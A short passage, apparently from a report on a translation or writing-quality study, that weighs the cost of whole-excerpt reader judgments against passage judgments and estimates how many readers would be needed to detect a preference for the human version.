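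When a novel has only two readers and they disagree, you can't tell whether opinion is evenly divided or one reader is unusual. More readers would help, but whole-excerpt judgments are expensive. Each took about 1.5 hours, or $41 at the rate LAIT paid, while a passage judgment took about six minutes and cost less than $3. If readers really prefer the human version 63% of the time, a study would need about 110 independent whole-excerpt judgments to have a good chance of detecting that preference. Those would cost around $4,500 before fees, which is more than LAIT spent on both kinds of reading. They would still cover only the first 30 pages of each novel.
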